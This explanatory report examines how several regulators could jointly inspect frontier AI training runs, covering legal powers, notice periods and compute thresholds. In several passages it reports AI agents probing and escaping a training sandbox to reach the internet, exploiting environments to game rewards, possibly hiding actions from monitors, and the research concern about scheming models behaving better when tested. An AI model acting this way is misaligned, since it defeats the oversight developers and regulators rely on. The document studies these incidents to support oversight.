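# Coordinating several authorities that inspect the same large AI training run: notice, information sharing and deference to a lead inspector

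## What inspecting a training run involves and why several authorities meet there

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially changes one. The largest runs use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and more than one public authority can claim the right to inspect them. The European Commission's AI Office oversees the makers of what the EU AI Act calls general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. In the United States, state attorneys general and federal bodies have powers or agreements of their own. Britain has a government testing institute, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). If governments ever agree a treaty on advanced AI, an international inspectorate would join them.

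To coordinate, these bodies need to settle who is told about a run or a planned inspection and when, who leads, how far the others may rely on the leader's work, what they may tell each other, and who resolves their disputes. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors, bank supervisors and data protection authorities have had to answer such questions for years. For AI, most of the answers have not yet been put into practice or do not exist. Here, an inspection means an authority's own examination of sites, records, staff, systems or models, in person or remotely, and does not include reading what a firm chooses to report.

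### Inside a training run

A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. In the first stage, pre-training, chips process an enormous amount of text and other data, adjusting the weights after each batch so that the model predicts the next piece a little better. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) described hundreds or thousands of chips, with fast connections between them, making thousands or millions of these adjustments over weeks or months. Those figures are three years old and are best read as minimums for the largest runs now.

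The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Some laws set a compute threshold, a total number of FLOP (such as 10^25 or 10^26) above which a duty applies. Suppose a cluster has 50,000 chips and each sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, a plausible round figure for a recent data-centre chip. The cluster then performs 2 × 10^19 FLOP a second, so it passes 10^25 in just under six days and reaches 10^26 in about 58. If an authority hears of this run at the lower threshold and then takes a month to arrange a visit, it will arrive when the run is more than half over.

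Post-training follows pre-training. Engineers show the model examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then set it tasks and reward the attempts that succeed (reinforcement learning, or RL). During RL, the model writes and runs code, searches, and uses tools inside a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to have no way out.

During training, the system saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment, and logs the chips' activity, the model's attempts and the rewards it received. People intervene constantly. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, explains that a developer who sees a run going wrong may repair the faulty grader and restart from an earlier checkpoint, or add fresh data meant to overwrite the unwanted behaviour. A run therefore branches like a tree,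 and the model on sale comes from the end of one branch, while others are abandoned. A firm can also pre-train in one data centre, do its RL in another and direct both from an office in a third jurisdiction.

### What there is to examine

An inspector learns little by walking through the data centre. Shavit pointed out that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that at most the code and data differ. Most of what matters is therefore in records, many of which an inspector can read remotely.

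| What the inspector examines | What it can show | Does it require presence on site? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Whether the firm has more capacity than it declared | Yes, to count and sample the machines |
| Compute and network logs | The size and timing of the run; whether a model reached outside its sandbox | No, but a visit lets the inspector compare the copy with the original |
| Training code and settings | How the run works, and how much of it is RL | No, though a firm may insist on its own premises or machines |
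| Training data, RL tasks and recorded attempts | Which behaviour the training rewarded | No, with the same caveat |
| Checkpoints | How the model's behaviour changed over the run | No |
| Records of staff decisions | What staff saw go wrong and what they did about it | No |
| Interviews | Whether the written record matches what happened | No, though a surprise works better in person |
| The model itself | What it can do and how it behaves under test | No |

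The chip count matters because the inspector can only sample chips they know about. In Shavit's scheme, the chips' built-in software occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in memory, and the firm records each run's data, settings and checkpoints in a transcript. The inspector picks chips at random and checks that retraining from the transcript would have produced the snapshots on them. If one chip in a hundred took part in an undeclared run, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300). That holds only if the sample is drawn from all the firm's chips, so it fails if the firm hides a building that contains some of them. The scheme was a design with open technical problems, and Shavit noted that many chips already on the market lacked the security features it needs.

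Apollo Research sets out several depths of access for remote work. At the shallowest, the developer runs the evaluator's tests on its own checkpoints and sends back the results. A better arrangement lets the evaluator query the checkpoints directly and follow up on anything odd. Still deeper access lets the evaluator read training data and RL records on machines the developer controls. A redacted log of the developer's decisions exposes fewer secrets than the data and might be easier to get.

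### Why look before the model is finished

On 20 September 2026 an AI agent in an OpenAI training run reached the internet, which the company's safety case had assumed it could not do. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* relays OpenAI's account. The agent's task was to find information about a person from clues in a blog post, using an offline copy of the web. When its searches found nothing, the agent began testing its network access, found a gap in the filtering and used it to send a public chatbot a trial question and then 18 more. The run failed to stop automatically, which caused confusion over whether it should have stopped. Staff halted it manually about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused other training of its most capable models and said it would not resume training this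 one.

So an authority that tests only finished models would never have examined this one. It is harder to say whether an inspector would have prevented anything, and OpenAI's own monitoring did raise the alert. But an outsider can check for a hole in a network filter or a stop mechanism that doesn't work. Such an inspection would need to cover more than the reward code. According to OpenAI, the reward signal already penalised this behaviour, so an inspector who had read only that code would have been wrongly reassured.

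OpenAI found the opposite fault when it investigated the earlier July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and were sometimes rewarded for it. One agent exploited a vulnerability to reach the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and collected the reward. Tests on the finished model might reveal this habit, but its cause is in the training records. OpenAI wrote in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

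Apollo Research makes a more speculative case about scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while hiding them from its developers. On this account, a scheming model escapes detection if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and if nobody can follow its reasoning well enough to guess what it would do in other circumstances. Both may be true by the final checkpoint. Earlier in training, the tendency might have been visible for a while before the model learned to hide it or further training made it harder to see. Developers can make the problem worse when they see reasoning that looks bad and train on better examples. Each fix is sensible on its own, but after enough rounds it becomes hard to tell whether they are just training the model to make its reasoning look good. Only the record of decisions would show how many rounds there had been.

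Apollo says it is very uncertain about this, and it has an interest in the answer because it intends to carry out such assessments itself. It also concedes that nobody has yet caught a schemer in the wild, so there is no way of knowing whether the tests work. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there is fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks for any very long-term goal. There is more support for the narrower concern that models behave better when they recognise a test. Apollo Research (2026) had warned in May that this could weaken evaluations as evidence, and an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR thinks developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that suspect they are being watched.

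Inspecting during training also gives inspectors more time. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and got four. Under a voluntary standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Tests at the end hold up a launch, so there is pressure to keep them short, but work done during a two-month run avoids this delay. UK AISI has also suggested testing at intervals over a model's life, including during training if the model overtakes the previous best on general benchmarks.

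### Why several authorities arrive at once

The chips, the company, the customers and the damage can each be in a different jurisdiction. Several authorities acted after the Hugging Face break-in. The Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena in August, in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A coalition of 15 states demanded answers about the same breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California opened its own investigation in September, served a subpoena and sued on 16 November, as The Vanguard USA reported in *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Four days later came news that Arizona had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other companies over an apparent infiltration of banks by AI agents (Claims Journal,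 *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents*, 2026). EU officials were also asking questions.

All of these came after the harm. The same authorities would meet when inspecting a run in progress, but with less time and more sensitive material. Rules on notice, information sharing and deference to a lead inspector can keep them from interfering with each other.

- **Notification** rules settle who tells whom, about what, and how early. A run notification goes from the developer to an authority and concerns the run. An inspection notice warns the firm that inspectors are coming. An inter-authority notice warns the other authorities.
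- **Information-sharing** rules settle what an authority may or must pass on from what it has learned, to whom and in what form.
- **Deference** rules have one authority refrain from acting, or accept another's findings, under stated conditions. In the milder form, reliance, an authority uses the findings of the lead inspector (whoever plans and directs the inspection) but still decides for itself. Either way it can keep a residual power to step in.

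Suppose a company trains a model in two data centres, one in Ireland and one in Ohio. The AI Office, Ohio's attorney general and UK AISI all take an interest, but have not agreed how to coordinate. The AI Office and the attorney general both demand the March compute logs, in different formats, so the same engineers spend a fortnight producing them twice. Neither asks about the network controls around the RL sandbox, because each assumes the other has. UK AISI tells its usual contact at the company that it will delay its own tests until after the attorney general's visit, which was meant to be a surprise. After the visit, the attorney general emails notes that describe the company's new training method to the other two authorities, which pass them on.

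The rules exist to prevent those four failures: duplicated work, a gap that each authority thinks another covers, a warning that reaches the inspected party too early, and a leaked secret. Preventing one can make another more likely. Notice between authorities would have spared the engineers, but every additional office that knows the date is another way for the firm to learn it. Deference to a lead inspector saves work, but it can widen a gap if the other authorities assume the lead looked at more than it did. Sharing information closes gaps but increases the risk of leaks. Apollo Research distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that fit in a sentence or two. A firm can protect the first kind by limiting how much data leaves its machines, but no technical control helps with the second once someone has read the sentence.

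### How much practice exists

As of late November 2026, there seems to be no documented case of two or more public authorities inspecting the same training run. This doesn't prove that none took place, because the press could have missed a confidential inspection.

In the nearest precedent, the American and British safety institutes both evaluated a version of o1 before its deployment, according to OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024). *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the American institute, by then called CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and that experts from several federal agencies could take part. This gives agencies experience of sharing a test, but of a model rather than a training run. The public may also be seeing less of this work. In November, the Associated Press'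 *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the institute, now called CAISSI, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

Access has depended a good deal on companies' goodwill. In May, before the EU's enforcement powers took effect, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that UK AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos model directly, while the Commission had met with the company four or five times and still had no access to the model.

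The AI Office has since begun to use its powers by sending written requests. Its first formal requests for information went out in late August, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes, and in early November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission was asking because it had received incident reports but had no overall view, and had learned of some cases from the press. Written requests also let the firm choose what to disclose. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted extracts; OpenAI says that it has engaged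 constructively, and no court has tested the claim.

Private bodies have had more inside access than any of these letters produced. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings, three weeks after OpenAI restarted training on 1 October.

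## Listing the authorities and what each may demand

A coordination plan starts with a list of every authority that might inspect the run and what each one can make the developer do. The list should give the legal basis for each power, the event that triggers it and the penalty for refusing. An authority that has one power may lack another. For example, an office that receives reports may have no right to ask follow-up questions, and an office that can test a model may be unable to enter the building where the developer is training it.

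The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Authority and legal basis | Trigger | What it may do | If the firm refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, over models: AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 | A general-purpose AI model, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Receive notifications and reports; demand documents; test the model; have it restricted or withdrawn from the market | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
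| EU AI Office, over AI systems: AI Act, Articles 75 and 75a | A system built on the same company's model, or part of a very large platform or search engine | Demand documents; enter premises in the Union; question staff; order access to the system | Fines; national police can help officials get in |
| National authorities in the EU: AI Act, Article 75a | A request from the AI Office | Inspect AI systems on its behalf, in their own territory | Depends on national law |
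| California: SB 53 | A developer trains, or starts training, a model above 10^26 FLOP | Receive reports | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027). Illinois: SB 315 | Frontier AI development, as each act defines it | Receive reports | Depends on the act |
| State attorneys general: general state law | A suspected breach of state law | Demand documents and testimony | Court order; lawsuit |
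| Federal Trade Commission: FTC Act | A suspected unfair or deceptive practice | Demand documents, written answers and testimony | Court order |
| Committees of Congress | Their own inquiry | Demand documents and testimony | Contempt proceedings |
| US federal testing institute (CAISI, now CAISSI): agreements | The developer's consent | Test models | Nothing |
| UK AISI: agreements | The developer's consent | Test models | Nothing |
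| Cyberspace Administration of China and other regulators: 2023 measures on generative AI | A service offered to the public in China | Inspect the service; demand explanations of training data and algorithms | Warning, order to correct, suspension of the service |

No authority in the table has an express power to stop a training run.

### What the EU can demand about a model

The AI Act treats the AI Office and the Commission as one authority. That authority's powers over models are in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the European Commission's online edition of the Act as amended in July 2026.

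Under Article 91, the Commission may ask a model's provider for the documentation the Act requires the provider to keep, and for any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. That other information could include compute logs, RL tasks or the record of staff decisions, if the Commission can explain why it needs them. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline.

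Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may do so if the information it gathered under Article 91 isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. An evaluation for systemic risk doesn't require a written request first, so the AI Office would save time by relying on that ground with three weeks of a run left.

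Under Article 93, the Commission may ask the provider to comply with its obligations, to mitigate a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A firm that refuses any of these requests, or withholds access, can be fined under Article 101. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. However, the articles on models do not let officials take access that a firm has withheld.

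The text of Article 92 is vague about what access means. It mentions APIs, the software interfaces through which customers use a model, and other suitable technical means, including source code. The Commission filled in the details in July in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. Access may now include:

- the source code and the weights
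- the firm's internal access routes
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the means to inspect and change the system's state while an evaluator interacts with it
- every level of access that the firm gives its own employees, and potentially more.

The firm may not keep technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can set minimum connection speeds, so a firm can't claim to comply while providing access too slow to run the tests.

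The Commission's access must also suit the aims of the evaluation, and its decision must specify the components, conditions and deadline. The list includes the infrastructure that hosts a model, meaning the machines on which it answers queries, but omits the training cluster, the training data and the RL sandbox, which matter to anyone inspecting a run. Employee-level access might cover all three, since engineers use them daily, but a firm could argue that the clause gives access to a model and that a training cluster isn't part of one. The clause is four months old, and no court seems to have ruled on it.

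The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, a firm could read the test questions from its own logs and train the model to pass them, or work out what the inspectors suspect. But another authority may need those logs as evidence. Suppose Ohio's attorney general later asks for the access logs to check whether anyone copied the weights in March, and finds four days missing because the AI Office was testing. The gap looks like concealment unless the AI Office kept its own record of the session and can confirm the dates. The regulation doesn't require the AI Office to tell other authorities that logging was off, so a coordination plan should require it.

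The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It may choose them through an open call, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, through ordinary procurement, or directly from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that advises the AI Office. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider, the expert's earlier appointments by the Commission, and the expert's contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the past 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and accept confidentiality duties, and the provider may object if it gives reasons.

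The regulation requires the Commission to take those contracts into account, but they don't automatically disqualify an expert. Few organisations can do this work, and most gained their experience by working with developers, so a strict rule would leave the Commission with independent experts who had never examined a training run from the inside. If the Commission wanted METR to examine an OpenAI model, for example, it would have to weigh the terms of METR's review of OpenAI's internal system earlier this year.

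In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage, for instance to health, and the Commission must find that, at first sight, the firm has broken the Act. A firm whose launch is blocked could argue that such an order needs a firmer basis in the Act, which asked the Commission for detailed rules on evaluations and for procedures and safeguards around fines.

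### When EU officials can enter a building

The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, gave the AI Office a right of entry, but not a right to inspect training runs. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Office now has exclusive supervision of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or group, and of systems integrated into the largest online platforms and search engines. A system is the product, such as a chatbot, rather than the model inside it. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists several exceptions to this supervision, including systems for law enforcement, border management and the courts. The new powers have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

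*Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, allows the AI Office's officials to enter the operator's business premises in the Union, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the operator obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. A national authority can also carry out the inspection for the AI Office.

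These powers apply to AI systems. Articles 91 to 93, which cover models, contain no similar powers. If a company sells a chatbot in the EU, officials can enter its Dublin office to investigate the chatbot, and may find records there of how the company trained the underlying model. But they can't use the same article to visit a data centre just because the company is training its next model there.

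Location also limits the power, which does not extend to a data centre in Ohio. It may not extend to one in Ireland either if the developer rents it from a cloud company, because the right of entry covers the premises of the operator concerned.

### Whether EU powers reach a run in progress

The Act's definitions suggest that its powers over general-purpose AI models don't cover a model still in training. The definition of a general-purpose AI model on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* page excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A provider is someone who develops a model and places it on the market. The scope clause in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers providers who place models on the Union market, wherever they are based. So in the third week of pre-training, a company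 could say that it has no general-purpose AI model yet and isn't the provider of one.

The duty to notify is hard to reconcile with the argument that the Act ignores a model until launch. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold for systemic risk, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission reasons that firms allocate their computing power in advance, so they should estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins and notify if it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider may therefore have to notify the Commission before training begins.

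The Commission reads other parts of the Act the same way. In its guidelines, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, and it remains the same model whatever the provider does to it afterwards. Throughout that life, providers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate risks, and any provider that hasn't signed up to an approved code of practice may face more requests for information and access. The European Commission's *General FAQ* tells providers to notify the Commission when they are developing a model with systemic risk. The July regulation also supports this reading, since an order to keep a model off the market is useful only before the model's release.

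None of this settles the matter, because the guidelines aren't binding, as the Commission acknowledges, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. In the guidelines, the AI Office only "encourages close informal cooperation" while a training run is under way, which may mean it isn't sure it can insist.

How far the powers extend probably depends on what the firm is training:

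- If the firm is training a model already on sale in the EU, the AI Office has a good case for using all its powers over models. There is plainly a provider, and on the Commission's reading the new version is the same model.
- If the firm is pre-training a new model that it intends to sell in the EU, it has to notify. A request for documents has decent support. A compulsory test of an unfinished checkpoint is arguable, and nobody seems to have tried one.
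- If the firm says the model is for internal use only, the AI Office's position is weakest. The guidelines count internal use as placing on the market when it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the Union. A model that only speeds up the firm's own research may do neither.

This matters for cases like OpenAI's abandoned run, which reached the internet in September. If the model was built on a pre-trained base that OpenAI also sells in Europe, the Commission could treat the abandoned branch as part of a marketed model's lifecycle and ask for its records. If the base was new, OpenAI could reply that the model was never on the market. The AI Office therefore has the weakest claim to inspect a run that goes wrong early and that the firm then abandons, although an inspector might learn the most from such a run.

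The AI Office has no express power to halt training. It could argue that a pause is one of the mitigation measures it may request under Article 93, but it would need to complete an evaluation first.

### What American authorities can demand

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to a developer that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It therefore clearly covers a run in progress, but no clause lets a Californian official enter a data centre or query a checkpoint. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the California Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the same office summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The attorney general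 can sue for penalties.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the law as a scheme in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. For now, the checking is less developed than the companies' part of the scheme. The report says California still has to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

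The same report says SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state. It also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. A planner shouldn't copy California's entry into the row for Illinois's SB 315, because a law of this type can require an outside audit without giving officials any right to carry one out. The planner has to check each act for both provisions.

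Attorneys general have stronger powers under general state law. Those of Alabama and California both served subpoenas after the Hugging Face break-in. These powers apply to any company, regardless of how much compute it uses, but they require a suspected breach of the law, so an attorney general has little ground to demand the records of a run in which nothing appears to have gone wrong. The officials holding these powers will also change, since Democrats won new attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Incoming chairs in Congress have promised to investigate AI companies, so committee subpoenas may soon compete for the same engineers' time.

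The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, opened a probe of AI developers in 2026. It can compel documents, written answers and testimony, and asks a court to enforce the demand if a firm refuses. Because consumer protection law covers unfair and deceptive practices, the FTC has an interest in whether a developer's public statements about safety are true. If a firm claimed to monitor every training run and the FTC found from the logs that it had not, the FTC would have a case. But while the FTC can gather evidence of what a company did and said, it has no programme for testing checkpoints.

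The federal testing institute, by contrast, has the technical staff but no power to compel. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would create a process for testing and verifying models, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The bill would build on that technical base but apparently would not change who can stop a run.

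Other bills go further. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This would be an express power to stop a training run, even for a model the firm doesn't intend to sell. The AI Kill Switch Act would require firms to be able to shut their systems down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but only after certain catastrophic incidents, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow intervention before the harm occurs.

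These are proposals, so they belong on a separate sheet. Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain because Democrats will control Congress from January while a Republican holds the White House. Lau and colleagues also cite a Politico report that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking the FRONTIER Act to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

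### Britain and China

UK AISI has tested more unreleased models than most regulators have seen, but no statute obliges a developer to give it access. Its row is therefore similar to the American institute's. The practical difference for a run outside Britain is that UK AISI is a foreign government body, so a developer may want its own government's approval before showing it anything sensitive.

Under China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies can inspect a service, and the provider must cooperate and explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules and its algorithms. But the measures cover services offered to the public in China and exclude research and development that hasn't led to one. Lawyers could therefore dispute whether they apply to a half-trained model, much as they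 could under European law. An American developer with no public service in China probably has no Chinese authority to list.

### Two errors in reading the list

Planners can easily mistake a reporting duty for an inspection power. For example, a plan might say California covers the RL sandbox because the developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But the Office would learn about a hole in the network filter only after an agent had gone through it, and only if the firm noticed and judged the incident serious enough to report. The EU's notification is similarly limited. Under the Commission's guidelines, the firm should give its estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how it arrived at the estimate. The AI Office learns from this that a large run exists, but not how the firm contains its agents. Planners can check for an inspection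 power by looking for a clause that lets officials obtain something the firm has not chosen to write down. If they can't find one, the authority belongs under "receives reports", however serious the penalties for reporting late.

The other mistake is to count voluntary access as a right. Voluntary access can be quicker. UK AISI, for example, tested Mythos before the Commission had any access to it. But the firm decides how long voluntary access lasts, and SecureBio had no authority to appeal to when it lost a day of its agreed time with Astra. The risk is greater when other authorities stand back because a voluntary tester is already at work. If the firm then withdraws consent halfway through a two-month run, the AI Office has to consult the Board, draft a decision and set a deadline before it can test anything, and the run may finish first. So beside each voluntary entry, the planner should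 write the name of an authority that could compel the same access and how many days it would need.

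## Setting the notice periods: for the run, for the firm and between authorities

An authority with all the powers it needs can still arrive after the run is over, or find that the firm has spent three weeks preparing for the visit. To avoid this, a coordination plan has to set separate periods for the run notification, the inspection notice and the notice between authorities.

| | Run notification | Inspection notice | Inter-authority notice |
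|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Developer | Inspecting authority | Inspecting authority |
| Recipient | The authority whose law sets the threshold | The firm or, under a treaty, the host state | Other authorities with a claim on the run |
| Content | Size of the run and how the firm estimated it; ideally also sites and dates | Legal basis, purpose, what the firm must make available and when | Place, date and subject, and what the recipient should avoid doing |
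| Deadline in the nearest existing rule | Without delay, and within two weeks at most (AI Act) | From no warning to a week; set case by case under the AI Act | "In good time" (EU competition law) |
| If it comes too late | A fine; the run may be over | The firm can't produce the right people or records | Two authorities turn up in the same week |
| If it comes too early | Little harm, though the plan may change | Evidence may disappear | Someone may warn the firm |

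No AI law sets all three, so parts of the table come from other fields.

### When the authority hears of the run

In the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, the two-week period in Article 52 begins either when the model meets the threshold or when "it becomes known that it will be met". For a large run, these dates can be more than a month apart.

Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, and a planned total of 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

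- The cluster performs 100,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second.
- It passes 10^25 after 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days.
- It reaches 3 × 10^26 after 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days.

If the firm waits until the chips pass the threshold and then takes the full two weeks, its notice arrives on day 17. By then the run is about a fifth complete, and the cluster has done nearly six times the threshold amount of computation.

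The proportion gets worse as clusters grow, because the two weeks stay fixed while the run gets shorter.

| Run | Passes 10^25 | Notice two weeks later | Run ends | Share of the run already over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips, 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Day 2.9 | Day 16.9 | Day 86.8 | 19% |
| 200,000 chips, 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Day 1.4 | Day 15.4 | Day 43.4 | 36% |
| 200,000 chips, 10^26 FLOP | Day 1.4 | Day 15.4 | Day 14.5 | All of it |

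The earlier starting point avoids most of this. According to Recital 112 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, that starting point is especially relevant to compute thresholds because firms allocate computing power in advance. If the firm in the example settled its allocation 30 days before training began, its two weeks would end with 16 days left before the start.

The firm can also estimate the run's compute that early. According to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, the Commission's guidelines let a provider estimate compute either by tracking the use of its chips or from the design of the model. Tracking works only once the run has started, but the firm can use the design method as soon as it has chosen the number of parameters (the numbers in the weights) and the number of tokens (word fragments) in the data. Training a standard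 language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token, so a model with one trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens of data needs about 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

A firm can still argue about when it "knew", because plans change, a first attempt may fail in its first week, and managers may call an allocation provisional until the last moment. A coordination plan should therefore tie the notice to an event that leaves a dated record, such as the firm reserving the chips or approving the budget. If the firm rents its cluster, the cloud company will also have a copy of the contract.

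### What the notice should contain

Article 52 requires only the information that shows the model meets the condition, though the provider may add arguments that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. An inspector can't learn from either where to go. For coordination, the most useful additions are the sites, the planned start and end dates, the share of the work that is RL, and a contact who can answer questions during the run. The sites determine which other authorities have a claim to inspect. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres act as one, so a notice that names only the largest data centre may leave out a jurisdiction.

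The notice should also cover later changes. The threshold is based on a model's cumulative training compute, as the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge explains, so a model crosses it only once. Suppose a firm notifies the Commission of a base model in March and starts a new round of RL on it in September. If it is still the same model, as the Commission's guidelines suggest, Article 52 doesn't appear to require a second notice. The agent that reached the internet in September was in an OpenAI training run of roughly this kind. An authority relying on a notice like the March one wouldn't have known the run was under way. A plan can fill this gap by having the firm send a short update whenever it starts a major new stage, moves to another site or restarts from an earlier checkpoint after a fault.

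A provider that fails to notify can be fined. The Commission may also designate the model as one with systemic risk on its own initiative, but it must first learn that the model exists. Scher and Thiergart doubt that governments can reliably find hidden data centres and prefer to track chips through the supply chain, backed by interviews and whistleblower programmes. They are concerned with a well-resourced state trying to cheat on a treaty. A company that intends to sell its model in Europe can't hide it for long, so late notice is a more likely problem than concealment.

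### The American notice that disappeared

The United States briefly required companies to report further ahead. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or intended to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Companies also had to report large computing clusters and their locations. In September 2024 the department proposed quarterly reports covering current activity and anything planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the proposal.

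The 10^26 threshold was ten times the European one. In the 87-day example, the cluster passes it on day 29, so a duty that began only then would have been worse than Europe's. The six-month forecast would have made up for this by getting the report to authorities before the run started. It would have worked less well for a run that the firm planned and began just after filing a quarterly report, since an 87-day run could finish before the next report was due.

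Nothing comparable seems to have replaced it. California's SB 53 applies once training has begun, but National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main duties, none of which is to give notice of a run. Firms must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office also receives summaries of risks from internal use every three months, unless the firm specifies another reasonable schedule, so the whole example run could fall between two summaries. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as oversight built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

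Federal policy now focuses on model release. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, called for a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that the White House intends to keep that framework secret. She argues that the government could publish the thresholds that trigger a review while keeping its tests classified, as it has long done with export controls on encryption. Other authorities also need those thresholds, because they can't plan around a review without knowing which models it covers.

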